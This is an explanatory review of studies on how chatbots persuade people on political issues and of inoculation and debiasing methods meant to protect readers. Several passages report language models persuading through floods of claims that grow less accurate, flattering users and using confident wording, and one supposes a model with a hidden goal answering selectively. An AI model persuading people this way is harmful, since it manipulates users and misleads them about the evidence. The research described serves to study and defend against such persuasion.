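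Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They randomly gave each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Some came from psychology, such as telling stories or reframing an issue to suit the listener's moral values. Another was to concentrate on facts and evidence, and a basic version was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

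The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points compared with a control group, against 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, a technique campaigners use on the doorstep, both did worse than the basic instruction. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average.

The researchers then counted checkable claims. Strategies that produced more of them were more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. The average correlation was 0.76, but the 95% interval is wide, from 0.05 to 0.99, because there were only eight strategies to compare.

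In a check of 466,769 claims, the methods that made models more persuasive, including instructing them to use facts, also made them less accurate. A voter who preferred the chatbot that offered the most evidence would therefore tend to get less accurate evidence.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied chatbot conversations about the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. According to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the research, facts and evidence about policy persuaded people more than arguments about the candidates' personalities. In all three countries, models supporting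 candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai (2025) raise the same concern about accuracy in a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, and note elsewhere that the models made these errors despite instructions to be truthful.

The claim in the subheading of Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that AIs are equally persuasive whether they are lying or telling the truth is too general. It fits people who are unsure of the facts, but not the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues who were confident and correct.

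### What happens when a model has to slow down

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested the account more directly by limiting how much a model could write. It compared AI with several kinds of human persuader on British policy issues. The most persuasive people were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more.

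The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards the debaters made about 54% more checkable claims, but this was only 1.6 more per conversation, and they did not become significantly more persuasive.

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 51 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without these limits, it did 4.2 points better.

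So the model's advantage over skilled people came from how much it could write in the time available, not from subtler wording. But the experiment doesn't show why quantity persuaded people, because the limits changed several things at once. A longer reply contains more claims, looks more thorough, and leaves the other person less time to think of an objection.

### When counting facts is itself a mistake

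The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a woman knows little about nuclear power, and a chatbot gives her 25 facts in favour of it. She might weigh each fact and change her mind because the evidence is good. Or she might be unable to judge most of them and assume that so many facts must make a strong case. An experimenter who counts claims and measures opinions will see the same result either way. In the second case, she has used a shortcut, which a persuader can exploit like any other.

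With human speakers, it is a fairly good shortcut. Imagine that a neighbour could come up with 25 relevant facts 40% of the time if his view were true but only 10% of the time if it were false. In the notation of probability, hearing them should change her odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{25 facts})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{25 facts})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{25 facts} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{25 facts} \mid \text{false})}$$

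If she started at 50%, her odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. But a language model can produce 25 supporting facts for nearly any view. If it would do so 95% of the time whether the view was true or false, the last fraction is 1 and she should stay at 50%. As with the shortcut in the medical test, counting facts works in one setting but fails in another. She may still learn something from individual facts, but their number is not evidence for the view.

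Some evidence suggests that people do more than count arguments. Jones and colleagues compared conversations with hints that gave an answer but no reasons. The conversations were much more persuasive (42% against 17%), and the truth had an advantage only in conversations. People who knew something about the subject were evidently responding to the content of the argument. In the debater study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

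Other findings are hard to explain by the number of claims alone. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also had models write at least a dozen replies at each turn, then sent the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about a third of a point. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as better choice of claims, clearer writing or tactics that nobody counted.

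Confident language may partly explain Claude's persuasiveness. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than human persuaders did, and that quiz takers complied more often with persuaders who used them. This difference in wording accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead of nearly 8. Yet DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall, so the effect was probably small.

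Flattery may also make a model more persuasive. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a model that flattered people in its first message was more likely to persuade them, even after the researchers controlled for how each person had opened the conversation. However, the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may have been easier to flatter people who were already starting to agree.

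The poor showing of psychological strategies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because moral reframing and deep canvassing don't exploit reasoning errors. A canvasser who listens to someone's experience and shares her own may be reasoning soundly with that person. None of the strategies described in the paper involved instructing a model to generalise from one case or ignore a base rate. The experiments show that a model persuades better with facts than with stories or appeals to values, but not how many of those facts were misleading.

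The selection of information complicates both accounts. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two political studies, Argyle points out that changing their minds in response to arguments is a good way for people to decide only if they can consider reliable information about many positions. A chatbot instructed to argue one side gives people information about only that side, so even careful readers can go wrong, as they could with the food supplement.

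### An experiment to separate the accounts

Researchers could separate weighing from counting by making up an issue on which nobody has any prior knowledge. For example, they might write a file of 100 findings about a fictional flood barrier, of which 30 favour building it and 70 do not. A model would then argue for the barrier in one of three ways, chosen at random:

- with five strong findings from the file
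- with the same five and 20 trivial details or restatements
- with 25 separate findings, all of them strong

The replies would have to be equally long and sound equally confident, which would mean filling out the shorter list with neutral background.

If people weigh evidence, the 20 trivial details should add very little, and the 25 strong findings should persuade them most. If they go by the number of claims, the padded list should persuade them nearly as much as the strong one. Before answering, half the participants would also learn that the model had picked its findings from a file of 100, 70 of which supported the opposite conclusion. Anyone who understood the effect of that selection would move most of the way back to their original view, or past it.

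Bias triggers need a separate test. The researchers could replace one finding with a vivid story about a family that lost its home, keeping the number of claims and the rest of the text the same. If the story moved readers much further than a finding of equal weight as evidence, that would show that exploiting reasoning errors adds persuasive power that facts do not. Because the file contains all the evidence, the researchers could also work out how far each reader's final belief was from the one the evidence supports, which no experiment on real political issues can do.

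The best defence depends on why people are persuaded. People who are persuaded by the number of claims need to learn that a chatbot can easily produce a long list. People who weigh claims carefully but see only one side need to see the other side, and a lesson in spotting fallacies would do little for them.

### Outside the laboratory

All these effects were measured in people who had agreed to take part in a study, most of whom were paid by the researchers, and who read what the model wrote because that was the task. Nature Asia notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign. Voters would then also hear from the other side, and most of them could stop reading at any time.

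This objection is serious because the effect was tiny in Kalla's field experiment, the study closest to ordinary use. But the experiment covered only one policy, so it doesn't show that AI persuasion always fails outside the laboratory.

In the 2025 political experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. That is a substantial loss, but the remaining effect is still notable for a conversation that took about nine minutes.

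AI can also persuade people to donate real money. In the last of their experiments with debaters and other experts, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI was more than three times as effective at raising donations to Save the Children. But the canvassers don't normally persuade people by typing, and many people already approve of giving to a children's charity. Persuading strangers to give to a fraudulent charity would be a harder test, but researchers could not ethically run it with real money.

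## Inoculation against misleading techniques

Since the early 1960s, psychologists have tried to protect people from misleading arguments by first exposing them to weakened versions. William McGuire, who published the first experiments in 1961, showed people weak arguments against something they believed so that they could resist stronger ones. He compared this to vaccination, in which a weakened germ prepares the body to fight off the real one, and psychologists call the method inoculation. Many also call it prebunking, because the refutation comes before the misleading claim rather than after it, as in debunking.

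### Threat, weak attack and refutation

An inoculation begins by warning people that someone is likely to attack one of their beliefs. The warning makes them feel that the belief is vulnerable, which psychologists call threat, and this gives them a reason to prepare. They then see a weakened version of the attack and its refutation, so they have an answer ready.

Suppose a man believes that exercise helps people with low mood. A psychologist might warn him that he will soon read an article denying this. She might then show him one of its weaker arguments, that some people feel worse after a visit to the gym, and explain that one bad afternoon is weak evidence about the effect of several months of exercise. When he reads the article, he expects an attack on his belief and has already seen how to answer part of it.

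*Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises McGuire's main finding. People who had seen weakened attacks on a belief resisted a later strong attack better than people who had read only arguments in its favour or had no preparation. Reading only supporting arguments apparently gives people no practice in defending their view.

The protection also seems to spread to arguments that the inoculation did not cover. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) reports that a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found this "umbrella protection" across many studies. Ready-made answers would not help against arguments they don't fit, so people must also be learning something more general, or the warning itself must be making them more careful.

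Inoculation in this original form protects whatever belief people start with. A campaigner could use it to protect a false belief from the evidence against it, so resistance to persuasion is not good in itself. A defence against misleading text has to help people resist bad arguments while leaving them open to good ones.

### One claim or a whole technique

Psychologists can inoculate people against a particular claim or against a technique that many claims share. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) calls these issue-based and technique-based inoculation.

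Suppose a company plans to argue that a town must either accept a new waste incinerator or let rubbish pile up in the streets. An issue-based inoculation would warn residents about this argument and tell them that a nearby recycling plant has spare capacity. A technique-based inoculation would teach them how a false dilemma works, perhaps with a joke about an unrelated subject.

Knowing about the recycling plant helps residents answer the company, but it won't help them next month, when someone else says that the town must build a ring road or lose its shops. If they know about false dilemmas, they can ask in both cases whether there is a third option, though they will have to find the answer elsewhere.

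Technique-based inoculation is attractive when a language model can produce new claims faster than anyone can refute them. Its designers also don't have to settle every disputed fact, which can be very hard in politics.

### How a false dilemma works

The company's argument has two premises and a conclusion. Either the town builds the incinerator or rubbish piles up. Rubbish must not pile up. So the town must build the incinerator. If A stands for building the incinerator and B for rubbish piling up, the argument has this form:

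$$A \lor B, \quad \neg B, \quad \text{therefore } A$$

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false because it leaves out the recycling plant. Checking the logic will not reveal the problem, so the reader has to question the premise, as with GPT-3's claim that a plane's black box is painted black.

Some false dilemmas leave out a possibility, while others treat two compatible things as rivals. In research on inoculation videos, one test headline said that caffeine either keeps you awake for four hours or does nothing, which leaves out any effect in between. Another presented better education and dealing with street crime as alternatives, although a government can do both. So it helps readers to ask whether both options could be false and whether both could be true.

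A claim worded as "either/or" may be accurate, as when a surgeon says that a patient must either have an operation or lose her leg. Someone who has learned the technique properly will ask whether there is another treatment, rather than distrust the wording and doubt the surgeon as readily as the incinerator company.

### Five short videos

The best-known technique-based inoculations are five videos of about a minute and a half each, described in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made them with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The videos cover emotionally manipulative language, incoherence (arguments that contradict each other), false dilemmas, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each one warns viewers about the technique, explains what is wrong with it and shows a harmless example, such as a scene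 from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The researchers kept politics out of the examples so that viewers would not become defensive.

In six experiments with 6,464 Americans, participants watched either one of these videos or a video about freezer burn. They then saw ten invented social media posts, each in either a manipulative version or a neutral one of similar content and length, chosen at random. For each post, they rated how far they agreed that it used the technique, that it was trustworthy and that they would share it.

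The researchers measured discernment as the difference between people's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much larger this difference was among people who watched the inoculation video.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
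| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dilemmas | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The figures for recognition are the most impressive but probably the least informative, because someone who has just watched a video explaining false dichotomies will understand the question "does this post contain a false dichotomy?" better than someone who has watched one about freezer burn. Trustworthiness is a better measure because everyone knows what the word means. The effects on it were roughly a third to two-thirds as large as those on recognition.

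Asking people about manipulation may also have prompted them to look for it. When Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated the experiment on emotional language, they varied the order of the questions, and the video worked about equally well in every order. This only partly addresses the concern, because participants answered the same questions about all ten posts and so knew after the first one that manipulation was the subject.

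The benefits did not depend consistently on people's politics, education or score on a cognitive reflection test. The experiments show that the videos helped people notice manipulation and trust it less. But none measured whether the posts changed anyone's beliefs, so they do not show how much persuasion the videos prevented.

### Advertisements on YouTube and Instagram

Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. About 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube asked some of them which technique a headline contained, with four possible answers. The researchers compared 11,432 responses from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the advertisement.

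Viewers did about 5% better on average. The effect size (Cohen's h) was 0.09, a difference of at most 4.5 percentage points. This was statistically significant but just below 0.10, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance was worth caring about. The video on false dilemmas (0.13) did better than the one on emotional language (0.05). At about five cents per view, even a small effect could be worthwhile if it lasted and changed what people believed, but the study could not test whether it did either.

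Emotional language may have been harder because strong emotion is a fault only when the facts don't warrant it, whereas a false dilemma has a definite fault that a reader can point to. For example, one of the headlines said that a sick elderly person had received "TERRIBLE" care after an "ENORMOUS" wait, and outrage would be fair if that happened.

A later campaign on Instagram appeared to work much better. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, published in January 2026, reports on a 19-second video about emotional manipulation shown to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The video's weakened example was an invented headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". In a poll up to ten days later, 60% of the treatment group identified the manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of the control group. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%.

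But the treatment group included only people who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of those it reached. The researchers did not select the control group in the same way, and Instagram's advertising system did not let them assign people to groups purely at random. People who choose to watch a video about manipulation may already have been better at spotting it. That would also explain why the gap was just as large five months later, since an existing difference between the groups need not fade as memory of a video does. The researchers acknowledge that users selected themselves, and that only about 1% answered the poll.

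The YouTube comparison has a milder version of this problem, because viewers could skip the advertisement and the treatment group had chosen not to.

The Instagram poll offered two answers, so random guessing would have scored 50%. The control group scored lower than that, which suggests that many people found the wrong answer more natural. The treatment group scored only ten points above chance. Neither campaign included neutral headlines, so the gains may partly reflect greater suspicion.

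### How long the effect lasts

According to the Instagram study, inoculation often wears off, which makes its five-month result unusual. It cites work by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues that identifies memory as a leading predictor of how quickly the protection fades. In that work, short inoculations against a single tactic gave narrower protection than complicated ones covering several, but their effects lasted longer. Maertens and colleagues have also tested "boosters" aimed at memory, reasoning that people who have forgotten a lesson may need only a reminder.

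Designers of such a campaign have to choose how many techniques to teach. A video on one technique is easy to remember, but a persuader can use another, and most people will probably forget much of a course that covers ten.

### More discerning or more suspicious

The sharpest criticism of inoculation concerns games, particularly *Bad News*, in which players learn six common techniques by producing misinformation. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) had 196 people judge 18 fake headlines before and after playing either *Bad News* or an unrelated game. People who had played *Bad News* improved more at spotting the techniques. But the analysis included only fake headlines, so growing suspicious of everything would have produced the same result. According to *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, participants had also judged three true posts, which the published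 report left out.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. It found that when the true and fake items were comparable, the games made people more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling true from fake.

Researchers have used signal detection theory to study how readers tell true items from false ones. Psychologists apply the theory to any task where people must pick out something of interest from a noisy background. It assumes that every item seems suspicious to a reader to some degree. False items tend to seem more suspicious than true ones, but the two kinds overlap. The reader calls an item false if it seems more suspicious than some cut-off. Discrimination is how much more suspicious false items seem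 than true ones on average, and response bias reflects where the reader puts the cut-off.

Even the gap between ratings of true and false items, the usual measure of discernment, can change when only the cut-off moves. Suppose suspiciousness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of item, and false items average 1.5 points higher.

| Reader's cut-off | False items called false | True items called false | Gap |
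|---|---|---|---|
| High (trusting reader) | 50.0% | 6.7% | 43.3 points |
| Halfway between the averages | 77.3% | 22.7% | 54.7 points |
| Low (suspicious reader) | 93.3% | 50.0% | 43.3 points |

A trusting reader who moves her cut-off to the halfway point improves her gap by more than 11 points without getting any better at telling false items from true ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham avoided this problem by comparing performance across many cut-offs. Their method in effect measures how often a reader finds a randomly chosen false item more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. For this reader, the figure is about 86%, wherever she puts her cut-off.

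Two new tests supported the criticism. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports that the game made people more suspicious but had little if any effect on discrimination. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports a preregistered repeat, with Indian headlines, of an earlier study that had more favourable results. The researchers varied which headlines people saw before and after playing, because an easier second set could be mistaken for learning. Overall, they found no significant change in either discrimination or suspicion.

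The main reply, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), analyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos made people better at distinguishing reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Two of the researchers behind the five videos, Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, co-wrote the meta-analysis.

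This reply is strong because it uses the critics' own approach on far more data. But as Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation*, the experiments all came from the same wider research group. If they share a weakness, such as false test items that are unrealistically easy to spot, pooling 33 of them doesn't remove it. Stafford says the analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works but left some room for doubt.

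Some independent evidence fits the claim that inoculation helps modestly. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action. It did not meaningfully change how well they judged true statements, so it did not make them broadly suspicious.

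The conflicting results may both be right for the materials used. Teaching people about misleading techniques should help them tell misleading items from reliable ones when only the misleading items use those techniques. The posts in the video experiments were designed to differ in this way, but it is much less certain that ordinary true and false news does.

### Recognising a tactic and judging the truth

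Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues tested inoculation on ordinary news in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*. Two of their co-authors, Lewandowsky and Jigsaw's Beth Goldberg, had themselves worked on the five videos. According to a summary of the preprint by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the five experiments used headlines based on true and false content about current events. An inoculation against emotional language helped people identify emotional manipulation, but it didn't help them tell true content from false.

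The inoculation helped when combined with an accuracy prompt, a reminder to think about whether content is true, but neither worked alone. The researchers suggest that people tend to overlook accuracy on social media. If so, the reminder gives people a reason to use the clue the inoculation provides about what may be unreliable.

Emotional language is a less useful clue that a story is false when many true stories use it too. If it appeared in 60% of false stories and 40% of true ones, a reader who rejected every emotional story would also reject 40% of the true ones. The video experiments were designed so that these figures were 100% and 0%.

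Supporters of inoculation can fairly say that they never promised to teach people which claims are true. Roozenbeek and colleagues note that their manipulative posts were not necessarily false. On this view, a reader who sees through an emotional appeal and then believes an accurate story for its evidence has benefited, even if accuracy scores don't measure that benefit. But most people worry about manipulation because of what it leads others to believe and do, so a defence that only helps readers recognise manipulation is incomplete.

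People who have learned to recognize a misleading technique may also fail to do so when nobody asks them about it. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) had 3,832 people use an imitation social media feed as they normally would. Partway through, everyone watched either the inoculation video on emotional language or an unrelated one. The researchers recorded how long people looked at each post and whether they liked or shared it.

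With real tweets, the inoculation made almost no difference. This is weaker evidence against inoculation than it seems, because an emotional tweet may be honest, and a well-taught reader would have no reason to avoid it. A further experiment provides stronger evidence. It used invented posts that experts had written to be manipulative for the original video studies, and mixed in posts that used the other four techniques. Sharing of the emotionally manipulative posts still did not fall. The data were about 50 times more likely if the inoculation had no effect than if it had one.

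Sharing fell only when the feed contained nothing but emotionally manipulative posts and their neutral counterparts, and then by a modest 0.16 standard deviations. Perhaps people applied the lesson only when the feed made the lesson's purpose obvious.

An earlier British experiment had more encouraging results. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people real misinformation posts in a simulated feed. Inoculation and labels marking posts as false both reduced engagement with the misinformation, but inoculation reduced it more. Wang and colleagues measured reactions to emotional language, whether or not the posts were misinformation, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that inoculation can change behaviour in a feed but won't necessarily do so.

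### Inoculation by conversation

Unlike a video, which gives everyone the same lesson, a chatbot can respond to what a person already thinks. To test whether this helps, Szabó and colleagues built Forty, a chatbot based on GPT-4o that first defended misinformation about health or nature and then guided participants through refuting it.

Each of 61 participants took four lessons, on binge drinking, dental hygiene, protecting nature, and exercise and mental health. In one lesson they talked to Forty, in one they read an essay supporting the true claim, in one they wrote their own refutations of common misconceptions, and in one they had no preparation. After each lesson, they read a persuasive essay that misused citations to argue against the true claim. They rated their certainty about the true claim on a 15-point scale at the start, after the preparation and after the persuasive essay.

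| Preparation | Average change after the attack | Average change from start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Chatbot | −0.50 | −1.35 |

In the first column, the chatbot did best, though it was significantly better only than no preparation, and not than reading or writing. But in the second column, people ended up closest to their original views after reading.

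The columns should nearly agree. Certainty rose by 0.24 points while people talked to the chatbot and fell by 0.50 after the attack, for an overall fall of 0.26, not 1.35. The most likely explanation is that Szabó and colleagues removed different people as outliers in each analysis. Removing outliers is risky in a study of resistance. If most people in the chatbot condition barely changed their minds, the few whom the attack strongly persuaded would count as outliers, and leaving them out would hide the failures the study was meant to find.

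Szabó and colleagues also subtracted each person's change without preparation from their change after each kind of lesson, because some people are easier to persuade than others. The chatbot then did significantly better than both reading and writing. But this subtraction should not affect a comparison of the same person's results after two lessons. If someone's certainty fell by 3 points without preparation, 2 after reading and 1 after the chatbot, the chatbot's lead over reading is one point with or without the subtraction. Something else in the analysis must have produced the new result.

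None of the three methods was significantly better than no preparation in a final analysis that allowed for differences between people and topics. The study shows that people will work through an inoculation with a chatbot and find it about as engaging as the alternatives, but not that the conversation protects them better.

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger experiment, which used AI to refute rumours about the 2024 American election. The polling company YouGov surveyed 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before election day and 4,385 of them again about a week after it. GPT-4o wrote refutations of rumours about non-citizens voting or dead people on the electoral rolls. About nine in ten participants discussed the material with a chatbot, and the rest read it as an article. A control group received AI-written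 material on other voting topics. Everyone then read real published articles that promoted the rumours.

Belief in the rumours began at about 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. After participants read the articles, it rose by about 0.19 points in the control group and fell by about 0.13 in the group that received the refutations. The difference of 0.32 points shrank to 0.20 after the election but remained statistically significant. Trust that votes in the national election would be counted accurately rose slightly at first, but the gain was no longer detectable after the result was known.

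Participants also became more doubtful about rumours on the topic they had not discussed, by 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 after the election. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broader resistance to election misinformation, but participants rated only false rumours, so they may instead have become quicker to dismiss any complaint about elections. Having them also rate a well-documented case of electoral error would have tested this.

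The chatbot was not clearly better than the article at reducing belief in rumours. The article group had only 624 people, so the experiment could have missed a small difference, but not a very large one. Linegar and colleagues suggest that the information itself produced most of the effect. If so, an article may be the better choice for refuting particular rumours, because it costs almost nothing to deliver.

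Both experiments mainly tested inoculation against particular claims. Forty covered the same four misconceptions as the later essay, and the election materials answered specific rumours. Neither experiment shows that a chatbot can teach people to recognise a misleading technique in a subject they have not discussed with it.

### What might carry over to AI-written arguments

Most of these studies used short posts, headlines or articles. Komissarov, who teaches courses on using AI, proposes inoculating people against the ways AI systems themselves mislead, such as agreeing with users too readily or sounding more authoritative than they should. He wants students to experience such failures under supervision instead of only hearing about them, and describes the idea as "theoretically grounded but empirically untested". His evidence is informal observations that students grew more selective in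 their trust as his courses went on.

The five videos cover only some of the techniques AI persuaders have used in other studies. Gemini appealed to fear and blamed other groups, and the videos on emotional language and scapegoating might help people notice this. But of the eight biases that Jaidka and Ahmed looked for in the Reddit comments, only the affect heuristic closely matches one of the videos, and that heuristic appeared in about a fifth of the comments. No video deals with answering an easier question in place of a harder one, or with treating a vivid case as typical.

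Fluent writing makes surface clues less useful. Readers who have learned to watch for words in all capitals or words such as "horrifying" can miss a misleading argument written calmly, and anyone can ask a model to write it that way. Teaching readers to check an argument's structure should work better, because a false dilemma leaves out other options whatever its tone.

Unlike a social media post, a model can also change its approach during a conversation. If someone answers "that's a false dilemma", it can concede the point and try another argument. An inoculated reader's general expectation that someone may be trying to mislead them could still help after the switch, but knowing how to answer one specific technique might not.

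The greatest difficulty is that AI persuasion is often mostly accurate. If models persuade mainly with large numbers of facts, lessons about insults and contradictions won't address the main problem. A more suitable inoculation would cover selective evidence. It could warn people that a chatbot can find true facts to support almost anything, and then describe water, without naming it, as a chemical that corrodes metal, is found in every tumour and kills thousands of people a year when inhaled. The refutation would explain that each statement is true but that the list leaves out the facts that would put them in proportion.

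People would then need a habit to go with the lesson, such as asking for the best evidence on the other side. They can ask a chatbot for this directly, which they can't do with an article. But a model with a hidden goal can answer selectively here too, so they would do better to ask a different source.

An inoculation that more than offsets the effect of a short article could easily fail against a long conversation with an AI. The election refutations lowered belief by about 3% of the scale, while the articles promoting the rumours raised it by 2% in the control group. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, most of the models raised belief by 12 to 23 points out of 100. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different claims and participants, and everyone in the conspiracy experiments began unsure.

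A direct test would randomly give people either a technique-based inoculation or an unrelated video, then have them discuss an issue with a model. The model would argue for a true claim with some people and a false one with others, and would use the technique from the inoculation in half of each set of conversations. If inoculated people changed their views less than the others only when the model used the technique, they would have learned to resist it, though they might also be rejecting some true claims because of how the model argued for them. If they changed their views less in every conversation, including those where the model argued honestly for a true claim, the inoculation would only have made them harder to persuade.

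## Training against particular biases

Debiasing tries to correct readers' own habits of judgement, regardless of who wrote the text or why, whereas inoculation prepares them for someone who is trying to mislead them. A reader who tends to generalise from single cases will do so from a chatbot's anecdote, an honest newspaper story or a relative's experience. Training that corrected the habit would help in all three cases, without requiring the reader to suspect anyone.

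### Changing the reader or changing the page

Some debiasing changes how information is presented instead of training people. Suppose one driver replaces a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20, and another replaces a car that does 34 with one that does 50. Over 100 miles, the first driver saves 1.25 gallons (from 6.25 to 5) and the second saves 0.94 (from 2.94 to 2), although the miles-per-gallon figures make the second seem to save more. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, note that consumers see this more easily when the figures are in gallons per 100 miles. The new format prevents the error, but it does not make consumers better at reading advertisements that use miles per gallon.

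Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) distinguish two ways of helping people decide, nudges and boosts. A nudge steers behaviour by arranging the choice, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. It relies on people's inertia without reducing it. A boost builds a competence, such as understanding health statistics, which people can use or ignore as they like. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling the two apart by taking the intervention away. If people go back to what they did before, it was probably a nudge, and if the change lasts, it was more likely a boost. They also recognise short-term boosts, such as rewriting one set of statistics more clearly, which help only with the problem at hand.

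Lasting boosts are an attractive defence against AI persuasion because the persuader controls the wording. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff make a similar point about medicine, where no government controls how drug companies, doctors and patient groups present their figures. A regulator can require clear numbers on a leaflet but can hardly do so for every reply a chatbot writes. But a boost works only if the reader cooperates, and the people who would gain most may not be interested.

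### Considering the opposite

People tend to accept evidence that suits them and look for faults in evidence that does not. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy on supporters and opponents of the death penalty, who read studies of whether it deters murder. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the same study as favourably or as harshly if its results had been the opposite.

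A supporter of the death penalty might read a study which found that murders fell in several states after they introduced it, and think that comparing murder rates before and after is a sensible method. If he then asked himself what he would have thought of the method had murders risen, he would realise that he would have objected that many other things could have changed in those years. That objection applies equally to the study he liked. An instruction to be fair would not have led him to notice this, since he presumably thought he was being fair already.

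Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. A parallel experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality had the same result. A manager who suspects a job applicant is outgoing may ask only about parties and teamwork, and almost anyone can give a few answers that seem to confirm her suspicion. Considering the opposite would lead her to ask about quiet evenings too. The method also worked without an explicit instruction, when the materials brought the opposite possibility to mind.

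Listing counterarguments also helps against anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the first figure they see. When Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer had experts list arguments against a suggested figure, the figure influenced the experts' own estimates less.

Unlike a general warning, the question about opposite results can make people rate unwelcome evidence higher as well as welcome evidence lower, so there is no obvious reason it would make them more suspicious overall. It could even make them easier to persuade. The AI comments on r/ChangeMyView argued against the poster's view, and a poster who tried to be even-handed might have given them more credit than they deserved.

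The method also depends on what the reader knows. Someone who has just heard 25 facts in favour of nuclear power from a chatbot may be unable to think of any against it, and may take that as a sign that there aren't any.

### Turning percentages into people

People who overlook base rates do much better when they see the statistics as counts of people, as in the medical test example. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff report that this format, known as natural frequencies, improved the answers of students, patients, doctors and lawyers. But it is a short-term boost, because it helps only when someone else has already rewritten the problem.

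In 2001, Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer published a computer tutorial that taught people to rewrite percentages as counts themselves. The learner picks a convenient total, such as 1,000 people, turns each percentage into a number of people out of that total, and finds the answer by counting. Fifteen weeks after the training, according to Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, people's performance had not dropped.

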